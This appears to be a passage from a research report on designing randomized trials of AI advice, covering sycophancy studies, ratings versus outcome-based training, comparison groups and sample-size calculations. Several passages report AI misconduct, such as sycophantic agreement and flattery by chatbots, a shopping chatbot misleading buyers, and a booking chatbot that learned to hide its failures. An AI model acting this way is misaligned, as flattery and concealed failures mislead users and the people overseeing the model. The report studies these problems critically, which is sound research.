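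*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on decisions because participants made some of them without AI. The researchers gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

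The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the way the person was already leaning. If people had taken these arguments at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected that. Instead, the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer.

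Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something useful from the chatbot's facts and opposing arguments while allowing for its bias. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as without AI. So sycophancy seems to have cancelled out much of the chatbot's influence without making people more extreme than they would have been on their own.

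These results may not carry over to quarrels and other personal matters, where people have more reason to want support. In tasks without a right answer, smaller differences between people don't show that anyone chose better.

Sycophancy can do more damage when the AI controls what evidence people see. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An AI that gave them examples fitting their current guess made them more confident but less likely to find the rule. People found the rule more often when they saw random examples that fit it, because some contradicted their guesses.

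The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer AI that agrees with them more. If they always did, training models on their approval would make the models increasingly sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

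Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was already sycophantic, so people may like some agreement but dislike a lot of it. That would also fit the complaints about GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of which gave more supporting than opposing arguments. But sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024, so user approval does not seem to have been steadily increasing it.

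### Judging advice after its consequences

If the problem is that people judge advice too early, developers could ask them to judge it later. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. In their method, a chatbot advises a shopper, the shopper decides what to buy, and an LLM works out whether the product meets the shopper's needs. The evaluator judges the advice only after these steps.

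Even an imperfect simulation can reduce the incentive to mislead. The LLM predicts what happens next from the facts about the product, not the chatbot's description of it, so exaggerating doesn't increase the chatbot's reward. A poor simulation could still teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong things.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 on immediate judgments and another on judgments made after the simulated outcome, using an LLM in place of human evaluators for both. They then randomly assigned 200 people in an online study to one version or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement.

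| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. People advised by the version trained on immediate judgments would have scored higher on average by buying nothing.

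This study comes much closer to testing the case against approval training than the trials of therapy or personal advice do, because it randomly assigned people to models that had been trained differently. The first ratings of the two versions were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one.

However, honesty was unusually important in this setting because the chatbot had the facts, the shopper had no other way to check them, and the answer was yes or no. People also chose from prewritten conversations about imaginary purchases. Simulating whether someone will be happier in a new job would be much harder, and an LLM's prediction might be no better than the person's own.

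### Why a null trial can't show that the training is at fault

When an AI does no better than a workbook in a trial, the way the AI was trained is only one possible reason. The workbook may be just as good, the problem may be hard to change with any advice, or people may not act on what they learn. In any of these cases, an AI trained on final outcomes might have done no better.

Bean and colleagues' trial also cannot show that approval training caused people to leave out symptoms or overlook correct suggestions. Different training might still help with both problems, for instance by rewarding models that ask good questions.

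Positive results also suggest that AI trained on approval can still give useful advice. Ordinary ChatGPT helped students at Middlebury College do better on a test they took without it, and an ordinary, sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

Changing a model's instructions can sometimes fix a problem without retraining. The chatbot that lowered Turkish students' exam scores and the tutor that did not were the same model with different instructions. The students' ratings would have been a poor guide to which was better for them, since those who were harmed didn't notice.

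The trials do support one part of the argument, that people often can't tell how much advice has helped them. Schimpf and colleagues found that people were much more satisfied with an AI career coach than with a written questionnaire, although both groups made similar progress toward their goals. This suggests that ratings may correlate only weakly with outcomes. But what matters for training is the correlation among answers that an AI might give to the same question, which the study didn't measure.

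### Should developers train on ratings or outcomes?

Ratings have practical advantages. A person can compare two answers in about a minute, and developers can collect thousands of comparisons on almost any subject. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 for each kind of advice they trained. The same person can also read both answers, which removes many irrelevant differences. Outcomes can't be compared this way, because a person who follows one piece of advice never finds out what would have happened with the other.

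Outcomes also vary for many reasons unrelated to the advice. Suppose one version of an AI improves people's health by 0.1 standard deviations more than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need to follow up nearly 1,600 people per version. Many users would not report back, and some would not want a company to know whether they had recovered, divorced or lost a court case. Even when Penda Health phoned its own patients about a week after their visits, it reached fewer than 40% of them.

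In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) uses statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to explain why existing patient records are an unreliable guide to which treatments work. If people who don't take statins are sicker to begin with, their records will make the drugs look more effective than they are. An AI that imitated doctors wouldn't need to estimate the drugs' effect, but it would repeat the doctors' mistakes. If doctors in some area prescribed statins based on cholesterol levels alone, it would do the same, whether or not this prevented heart attacks. Experiments could provide better evidence, but giving patients a treatment just to see what happens would be unethical outside a properly approved trial.

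Someone must also decide which outcomes count. A trial of statins may count heart attacks and strokes, but the drugs can also cause muscle pain and diarrhea. Weisenthal points out that patients differ in how much they would tolerate these side effects to reduce their risk. An AI trained only to prevent heart attacks would urge people to take statins even when they could reasonably refuse.

For personal decisions, the choice of which outcome to train for is even more open to dispute. After reflecting with an AI, people in Soh's career trial were less committed to their plans and later explored more careers. Developers would train the AI differently depending on whether they counted commitment or exploration as success. Ratings let the person who has to live with the result judge what counts as success, which is both a moral and a practical argument for using them.

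Training on outcomes would not end the incentive to manipulate people either. An AI rewarded for lower scores on a symptom questionnaire might learn to persuade people to report fewer symptoms, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to hide its failures. Measures that the AI can't influence directly, such as exam results or blood tests, would be safer, but they exist for only some kinds of advice.

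A simple improvement would be to ask raters about long-term benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare LLMs' answers with popular replies from an online forum on self-discipline. The LLMs ranked higher for overall effectiveness, and their lead grew when raters considered long-term benefit. The choice of question also affected how the LLMs ranked against each other, so training on ratings of long-term benefit could produce a different model from training on ratings of overall effectiveness. But nobody in the study followed the advice, so it can't show whether the raters' predictions of long-term benefit were right.

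Asking users to rate advice again after they have acted on it would keep much of what is good about ratings, because people would still judge by their own values, and they would know more about what happened. They still wouldn't know what would have happened without the advice, so someone who recovered from a cold might credit useless advice. When a question has a factual answer, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together, developers can check the advice directly, without relying on anyone's approval.

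### A trial that would settle the question

The clearest test would be to train two copies of one LLM on the same conversations, changing only whether people judged the advice immediately or several weeks later. Researchers would then randomly assign new users with real problems to one of the copies, or to the help they would normally use, and measure their first ratings and final outcomes. The outcomes should be ones neither copy was trained on, so that a copy couldn't succeed just by learning to do well on a particular questionnaire.

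If the problem is that users judge advice too early, the copy trained on later judgments should produce better outcomes, even if users don't like it more at first. If the two copies do equally well and the trial is large enough to detect a useful difference, the timing of the judgment probably matters little for that kind of advice. The copy trained on immediate ratings could also do better, because later ratings would be fewer and more affected by events unrelated to the advice.

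Including the group with their usual help would also show whether either copy is worth using. Without that group, researchers might find that one kind of training is better without realizing that both leave people no better off than a web search would.

Tutoring would be a good place to start, because a test a week later can show whether students learned anything, and the AI can't raise the score just by being persuasive. Purchases and benefit applications would also give fairly quick results. A trial of advice on careers or relationships would take much longer, and participants would first have to say what they hoped to achieve.

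## How should a trial be designed to show what caused its effect?

If researchers compared two copies of one AI that differed only in their training, they could attribute any difference in results to the training. Few trials of AI advice isolate a single difference like this. If people with a chatbot do better than people who get nothing, the trial can't show whether the advice, the attention, the conversation or something else caused the difference.

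### Choosing the comparison group

To measure the effect of one part, researchers need two groups that differ only in that part.

| Possible cause | Group to include | Comparison that gives its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An equally long chat with the same AI on a neutral topic | AI advice against neutral chat |
| Attention | Friendly check-ins without advice | Check-ins against no help |
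| Conversation | The same advice in writing | AI advice against written advice |
| Personal tailoring | The same AI without the person's details | Tailored against untailored AI |
| Extra time | More of the usual help, such as extra ordinary lessons | Extra usual help against the normal amount |
| Expectation | An inactive treatment that people expect to work as well as the AI | Inactive treatment against no help |
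| Human staff | The same contact with staff, without the AI | Staff contact against no help |

No trial needs all seven groups. A researcher who claims that conversation itself helps, for example, mainly needs a group that gets the written version, like the leaflets in the vaccination trial by Sehgal and colleagues.

Even a carefully matched comparison group can differ from the treatment group in more than one way. Limbic's therapy app and workbook taught the same lessons, but McFadyen and colleagues list several features that only the app had, including conversation, personalized sessions and progress tracking. If the app had reduced symptoms more than the workbook, the trial could not have shown which of these features was responsible.

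Keeping a control conversation neutral is also hard. The hobby chats in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues included advice about hobbies, and people enjoyed them. Telling the AI to make no suggestions would have better separated the effect of advice from the effect of conversation, though the chats might have felt less natural.

Expectation is the hardest cause to isolate because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Researchers can still hide which version of the chatbot each person is using. They can also describe each treatment to participants beforehand and ask how much they expect it to help. If participants expect much more from the chatbot than from a comparison treatment such as a workbook, that treatment is a poor control for expectation.

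Researchers should then check that the groups received different treatments. In the UK trial, 98.5% of conversations stayed on the assigned kind of topic. But telling GPT-4o to give actionable advice raised the share of its replies that contained advice by only about 2 percentage points. The instruction had no clear effect on whether people followed the advice, perhaps because it barely changed the conversations.

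### Splitting an effect into its parts

With four groups, a trial can add one ingredient at a time. Suppose everyone faces the same decision, and the groups spend about the same time on it. These figures are invented:

| Group | Correct decisions | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | |
| Written advice | 52% | 12 points, from content |
| AI that gives the same advice in conversation | 55% | 3 points, from conversation |
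| The same AI with the person's details | 60% | 5 points, from tailoring |

A trial with only the top and bottom groups would find that the AI raised the rate of correct decisions by 20 points. The two middle groups show that a leaflet could produce 12 of those points.

However, the split between conversation and tailoring may depend on the order in which researchers add them. A fifth group, which gets tailored advice in writing, would reveal this. Suppose 52% of that group decide correctly:

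| | General advice | Tailored advice |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | 52% | 52% |
| In conversation | 55% | 60% |

Tailoring adds 5 points in conversation but nothing in writing. If the trial had added tailoring before conversation, tailoring would have appeared to add 0 points and conversation 8. When the effect of one ingredient depends on whether people also get the other, statisticians call it an interaction.

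The four groups in this second table form a factorial design, in which researchers randomize people to two or more ingredients at once. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial that tested aspirin and a fish-oil component for preventing growths in the bowel. Participants got one, both or neither. To measure aspirin's effect, the researchers compared everyone who got it with everyone who did not, whether or not they also got the fish oil. Because each person counted in the tests of both treatments, the trial needed hardly more people than a trial of one treatment would.

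This saving depends on the treatments not interacting. When they interact, the comparison gives an average effect that may not apply to anyone. In the table above, tailoring appears to add 2.5 points, the average of its two effects, 0 and 5. Kahan and colleagues recommend also comparing the separate groups as a check, but those groups are smaller, so the results are less precise.

A trial with four equal groups needs about four times as many participants to detect an interaction of 5 points as to detect an average effect of 5 points. Kahan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide in advance whether they want to test several ingredients efficiently or find out whether the ingredients work together, because one trial can seldom do both well. They also warn that six ingredients, each present or absent, would create 64 groups, too many for most readers to make sense of.

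### The effect of using the advice

An intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering people an AI, but someone deciding whether to use one wants to know the effect of using it. Under some conditions, researchers can estimate this with a simple division:

Effect of use = difference in outcome between the assigned groups ÷ difference in the share who used the AI

Suppose researchers offer a chatbot to 1,000 people, 600 of whom use it, and another 1,000 people have no access. In the chatbot group, 560 people decide correctly, compared with 500 in the other group. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the 60 extra correct decisions all came from the 600 users, so using the chatbot raised their chance of a correct decision by 10 percentage points. Unlike a comparison of users with non-users, this calculation does not require the two kinds of people to have been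 alike to begin with.

This method also assumes that assignment changes how many people use the AI and affects the outcome only through that use. Another assumption is that nobody does the reverse of what assignment encourages, such as using the AI only when they are in the group without it. The result applies only to people whose use depended on their assignment, not to people who would have used the AI, or avoided it, in either group.

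In the UK trial, well-being at follow-up was 0.02 standard deviations lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group, and the share who followed advice was 0.16 higher. Dividing −0.02 by 0.16 gives −0.125 standard deviations, but this is not a valid estimate of how following the AI's advice affects well-being, for two reasons.

First, the conversation can affect well-being directly. Just after the conversation, people in the advice groups scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than people in the hobby group. Dividing that by 0.16 gives −0.56, which would mean that following the advice did large harm, but nobody had yet had time to follow it. The direct effect may have faded by the follow-up, but the trial can't show that it had fallen to zero.

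The other reason is that the two groups followed different advice. The formula treats the hobby group's 59.5% as people who took the same treatment as followers in the advice groups, but they had taken up suggestions about games or gardening, not about their health or marriage. Suppose the conversations had no lasting direct effect, and following personal advice raised people's well-being by 0.05 standard deviations while following hobby advice raised it by 0.10. The expected difference between the groups would be:

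(0.756 × 0.05) − (0.595 × 0.10) = −0.02

That matches the observed difference, although both kinds of advice helped everyone who followed them. Many other pairs of effects would match it too, so the trial's figures aren't enough to determine the effect of following personal advice.

The estimate would also have been very imprecise. Dividing by 0.16 makes the interval about six times as wide, so −0.07 to 0.04 becomes about −0.44 to 0.25, even if the difference in uptake is known exactly.

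A better test would give everyone the same kind of personal advice and send a random half of them reminders to act on it. If reminders raised the share who followed the advice by 20 percentage points, researchers could divide the difference in well-being between the two halves by 0.20 to estimate how following the advice affected the people who did so because of the reminders. This assumes that reminders affect well-being only by getting people to act, which would be wrong if the messages felt supportive or annoying. The trial would also need to be large, because an effect diluted to a fifth of its size takes about 25 times as many people to detect.

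### Why intermediate steps are hard to interpret

Researchers often want to know how a treatment worked, so they look at what happened between assignment and outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the report of the Penda trial, states that more complete notes and closer adherence to clinical standards "mediated" the fall in errors in the earlier study at the same clinics. "Mediated" means that the AI improved the notes and adherence, and that these improvements reduced errors.

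Fuller notes may have reduced errors, but random assignment of the AI does not establish this, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to write fuller notes. Conscientious clinicians may both write more and make fewer errors, so fuller notes could accompany fewer errors without preventing any. To conclude that fuller notes reduced errors, researchers must assume that they have measured and adjusted for everything that affects both.

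Luettgau and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for what in a conversation led people to follow advice. People followed advice more often when GPT-4o had flattered them more. But users shape their conversations, and the researchers point out that someone's personality could both draw flattery from the model and make them more likely to follow advice. Randomly assigning people to versions of the AI that flatter more or less would rule out this explanation.

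### How many people does a trial need?

For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people expected to have the outcome in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

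Suppose 2.0% of patients have a bad outcome under usual care, and researchers hope AI will cut this to 1.5%. The part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148, or about 0.0344. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.005² gives about 10,800 people per group. The number is large because the formula divides by the square of a small difference. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

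That figure assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. In the Penda trial, researchers randomized clinicians, because a clinician could not realistically work with the AI for one patient and forget what it had taught them for the next. Patients who share a clinician tend to have somewhat similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new clinician would. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

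Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients with the same clinician. With 94 patients per clinician, about the average in the Penda trial, and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.93. Each group then needs about 20,800 patients and more than 220 clinicians.

| Change to detect | People per group |
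|---|---|
| 40% to 52% (content, in the invented example) | 270 |
| 55% to 60% (tailoring) | 1,500 |
| 52% to 55% (conversation) | 4,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2.0% to 1.5%, with 94 patients per clinician | 20,800 |

A trial big enough to show that an AI is better than nothing can therefore be far too small to show why it is better. In the invented example, 270 people per group would usually be enough to show that written advice helps, but the trial would need 16 times as many to show reliably that conversation adds anything.

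Recruiting more clinicians is also more useful than following more patients per clinician. If outcomes among one clinician's patients have a correlation of 0.01, 94 of those patients provide as much information as 49 unrelated patients. Following 188 patients of the same clinician raises that equivalent only to 66, whereas adding a second clinician with 94 patients doubles it.

The researchers planned for only 9,000 visits in the Penda trial because they set out to detect a halving of treatment failures and assumed a design effect of 1.5. They later decided not to extend the trial because detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths would have required many more patients.

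Most medical trials of generative AI are far smaller. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of 73 trials, with a median of 100 participants. With 50 people in each of two groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.56 standard deviations. Most of the advice and teaching in the trials with good comparison groups had smaller effects than that, so many of these trials could easily miss a worthwhile benefit.

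### Choosing outcomes in advance

If researchers name only "depression" as a trial's outcome, they can still choose whether to measure it after four weeks or eight, compare final scores or changes in scores, and report the average or the share of people who recovered. Those three choices alone allow eight analyses of one questionnaire. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask researchers to specify exactly what they will measure, when they will measure it, and how they will analyze and combine the results. They also ask researchers to report and explain any later changes.

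Registration protects against selective reporting only if it is done early enough. McFadyen and colleagues registered the Limbic trial on 10 June 2024, five days after inviting people to take part. They also admitted people whose symptom scores were one point below the registered minimum. Neither departure is likely to have affected the findings much, since the six-week results did not yet exist, but registering before recruitment would have removed any doubt.

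Researchers should also decide in advance when to follow up, based on the decision being studied. A few weeks may be enough to judge the effect of a lesson, but judging advice about changing jobs may take six months or more. Measuring outcomes both early and late helps distinguish a temporary lift in mood from a lasting benefit.

When people use AI for many kinds of problems, one outcome may not fit everyone. The Penda researchers call this an open question in primary care, where blood pressure matters for one patient and a child's fever for another. They combined several kinds of treatment failure into one outcome. Two physicians judged each reported event, and a third decided if they could not agree. In a trial of personal advice, independent judges could assess each person's progress toward a goal that the person had set before assignment.

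### Measuring harm to individuals

An average can hide harm to a few people, so researchers should decide before the trial what counts as serious worsening, then count how many people in each group reach that point. Luettgau and colleagues did this with screening tests for depression and anxiety.

Those counts require large groups. Detecting an increase from 7% to 10% in the share of people who get worse would take about 1,350 people per group, over five times the size of the UK trial's hobby group. For rarer harms, a rule of thumb is that if nobody in a group of n people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. So a trial in which none of 2,000 chatbot users comes to serious harm cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean thousands of people harmed if millions use the chatbot.

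An AI can harm some people even if the same share of people get worse with its advice as without it. Suppose 7% get worse in both groups. The AI might have had no effect, or it might have harmed 3% of its users and protected another 3% who would otherwise have got worse. A trial measures only the net result, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the advice. If researchers suspect that some people are at risk, such as those with severe depression, they should plan to recruit enough of them to analyze separately.

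Some harms should also stop a trial. In the Penda trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or ending the trial. The researchers reported every serious event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. A trial of a consumer chatbot could do the same, with staff contacting participants directly instead of relying on them to report problems to the chatbot.

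### When the AI changes

Unlike a drug, a chatbot can change during a trial, because the company that runs it can update it at any time. If both groups are recruited over the same period, an update does not bias the comparison, but the result is then an average across two versions of the AI, one of which may no longer be available.

The simplest protection is to fix the version of the model. Many companies let researchers request a dated version through a programming interface, whereas the public app may change without notice and may include hidden instructions or tools such as web search. Naming the model is not enough to identify the version. Ko and colleagues point out that "GPT-4" covers several versions that perform differently.

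Researchers also need to record the model's settings and the instructions they gave it, because two trials could use the same model and still test quite different advice. One important setting is temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases hundreds of times. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the accuracy of its leading diagnosis fell from 100% to 89.4%, and the average number of different diagnoses it gave rose from 4.5 to about 26.

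The Penda report gives most of these details, including a temperature of 0.1. But it lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the trial began enrolling patients earlier, on 22 April. Either the model changed after the trial began or the date is a mistake. The researchers plan to publish the saved inputs and outputs, which may help others determine which explanation is right.

Researchers can also use saved transcripts to check whether the AI gave the intended advice, look for harmful replies that participants did not notice, and send people's opening messages to a newer model to see how it responds. Replaying the rest of a conversation is harder, because people would have replied differently to a different answer.

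By the time a long trial ends, a better model will usually be available. One solution is to keep the trial running, with the same outcomes and comparison group, and replace old models with new ones. People who get the new model should be compared only with people who joined during the same period. Including people who could not have been assigned to a treatment makes the comparison no longer random, as Kahan and colleagues explain in their advice on factorial trials that stop testing one treatment early.

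An adaptive trial changes as its results come in, for example by dropping a version that is doing badly. Researchers must set the rules beforehand. If they check the data five times at the usual threshold of 0.05 and stop as soon as a result is significant, a useless AI has about a 14% chance of appearing to work.

### The AI alone and simulated users

When decisions have right answers, researchers can also give the full facts to the AI and score its answers without a user. Bean and colleagues did this with their medical scenarios and found that most of the losses came from the interaction between the AI and its users. The test is cheap, and researchers can repeat it with each new model. If the AI alone improves but its users do not, the users probably don't need a more knowledgeable AI.

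Simulated users are also cheap. Researchers can have an LLM play thousands of users to find dangerous replies, test instructions before anyone sees them, and check whether an update has changed the AI's behavior. This might also help them choose two or three versions to test in a trial with people.

A simulation cannot show whether a frightened person will mention the important symptom, whether someone will act on advice that costs money, or whether they will be healthier in a month. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients poorly predicted what people did. Before relying on a simulation to rank versions of an AI, researchers should check that its ranking of some versions matches the ranking from a trial with people.

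### What reports leave out

Readers can judge a trial's design only if the report describes it. CONSORT, the main standard for reporting randomized trials, now has 30 items, including seven added in 2025. The new items include how researchers looked for harms, how they handled missing data, what treatment each group actually received, and the authors' conflicts of interest. The checklist does not measure a trial's quality, as Hopewell and colleagues stress, because a report can fully describe a trial whose comparison group was badly chosen.

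The CONSORT-AI extension appeared in 2020. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) set out a matching list, SPIRIT-AI, for the plans that researchers write before a trial. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* updated the parent standard, SPIRIT.

Ko and colleagues checked how well reports of generative AI trials followed CONSORT-AI. These are some of the results:

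| Information | Reports that gave it in full |
|---|---|
| What the AI was for | 99% |
| How the AI's output contributed to decisions or care | 51% |
| How researchers analyzed the AI's errors | 36% |
| Version of the AI | 23% |
| How they handled poor or missing input | 0% |

The scoring was strict. For instance, a report that gave the AI's version but not whether it had changed during the trial did not get full credit. But many of the omissions matter. Only 27% of reports gave the instructions the researchers had written for the AI, which are not on the CONSORT-AI checklist.

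Reports of trials with the public most often left out how the AI's output fed into decisions. Of the 38 reports on AI for patients and other laypeople, 6 explained this, compared with all 23 reports on AI for clinicians. Without that information, readers may not know whether researchers told participants how to interpret the advice or left them to work it out.

Better compliance with CONSORT-AI would solve only part of the problem. The nine reports that cited it fully covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% in the others. Ko and colleagues argue that some items do not suit chatbots. It makes sense to ask how researchers handled blurred X-rays, but a vague message from a worried patient is part of what a chatbot trial should test. Ko and colleagues propose a new extension that would cover the model and any connected tools, the date and method of access, the instructions and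 the settings.

Another recent standard, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), does not fill this gap because it does not apply to randomized trials. It covers studies that put health questions to a chatbot and grade its answers. Its checklist includes the exact model, the prompts and the dates of the queries, which would all be useful in a trial report. Huo and colleagues advise using the guideline together with the relevant trial standard until they produce an extension.

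### Conflicts of interest

A company that tests its own chatbot can influence the result without falsifying anything. It can choose a weak comparison group, train the chatbot's users more thoroughly than that group, measure the outcome its product is best at improving, or delay publishing a disappointing trial. Readers who are told about the conflict of interest can look for these choices, but disclosure doesn't remove the bias they cause.

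Conflicts of interest can also bias a trial against the AI being tested. Two researchers on the UK trial of GPT-4o list an affiliation with Limbic, which might benefit if general-purpose chatbots looked ineffective. There is no sign that this affected the trial, but readers need to know who employs the researchers even when the AI's maker is not involved.

Independent researchers should control the random assignment, the data and the decision to publish. A company could still supply the AI and correct technical mistakes in the report. If the trial compares the AI with another treatment, such as a workbook, people who believe in that treatment should design it or at least agree that it is a good version.

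### A trial of general-purpose AI advice

The following trial would test whether a general-purpose chatbot improves real decisions, such as whether to see a doctor, dispute a bill or apply for a benefit. An independent interviewer would record the facts of each person's case before random assignment. Experts would use this record to set the standard for judging the decisions, and researchers would use it to test the AI without the person.

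| Part of the trial | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with a decision to make within a month, including people who seldom use AI |
| Groups | Usual resources without a chatbot; usual resources plus an expert-written guide; usual resources plus the AI |
| Main outcome | Whether the person made an acceptable choice, according to experts who do not know the group |
| Other outcomes | Ratings and uptake after one month; health, money or case results after six months |
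| Harms | Serious losses, injuries and worsening distress, counted in every group and reviewed by an independent board |
| Size | About 2,200 people per group, or 6,700 in total |
| Analysis | Everyone in the group to which they were assigned, with the AI compared separately with each of the other groups |
| AI | One dated version, with its instructions, settings and transcripts saved |
| Control | Independent researchers, a public plan before recruitment and publication whatever the result |

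This size would give each of the two comparisons an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptable choices from 50% to 55%. The calculation uses a stricter significance threshold of 0.025 because two comparisons give two chances of a false positive, and it allows for 15% of people dropping out. The trial would be too small to detect rare harms or small differences in health.

Comparing the AI with usual resources would show whether adding it is worthwhile, and comparing it with the guide would show whether it does more than good written advice. If the AI did better than the guide, a second trial could test whether conversation or tailoring caused the advantage. When a new model came out, the researchers could add it as a fourth group and randomize new participants among all four.
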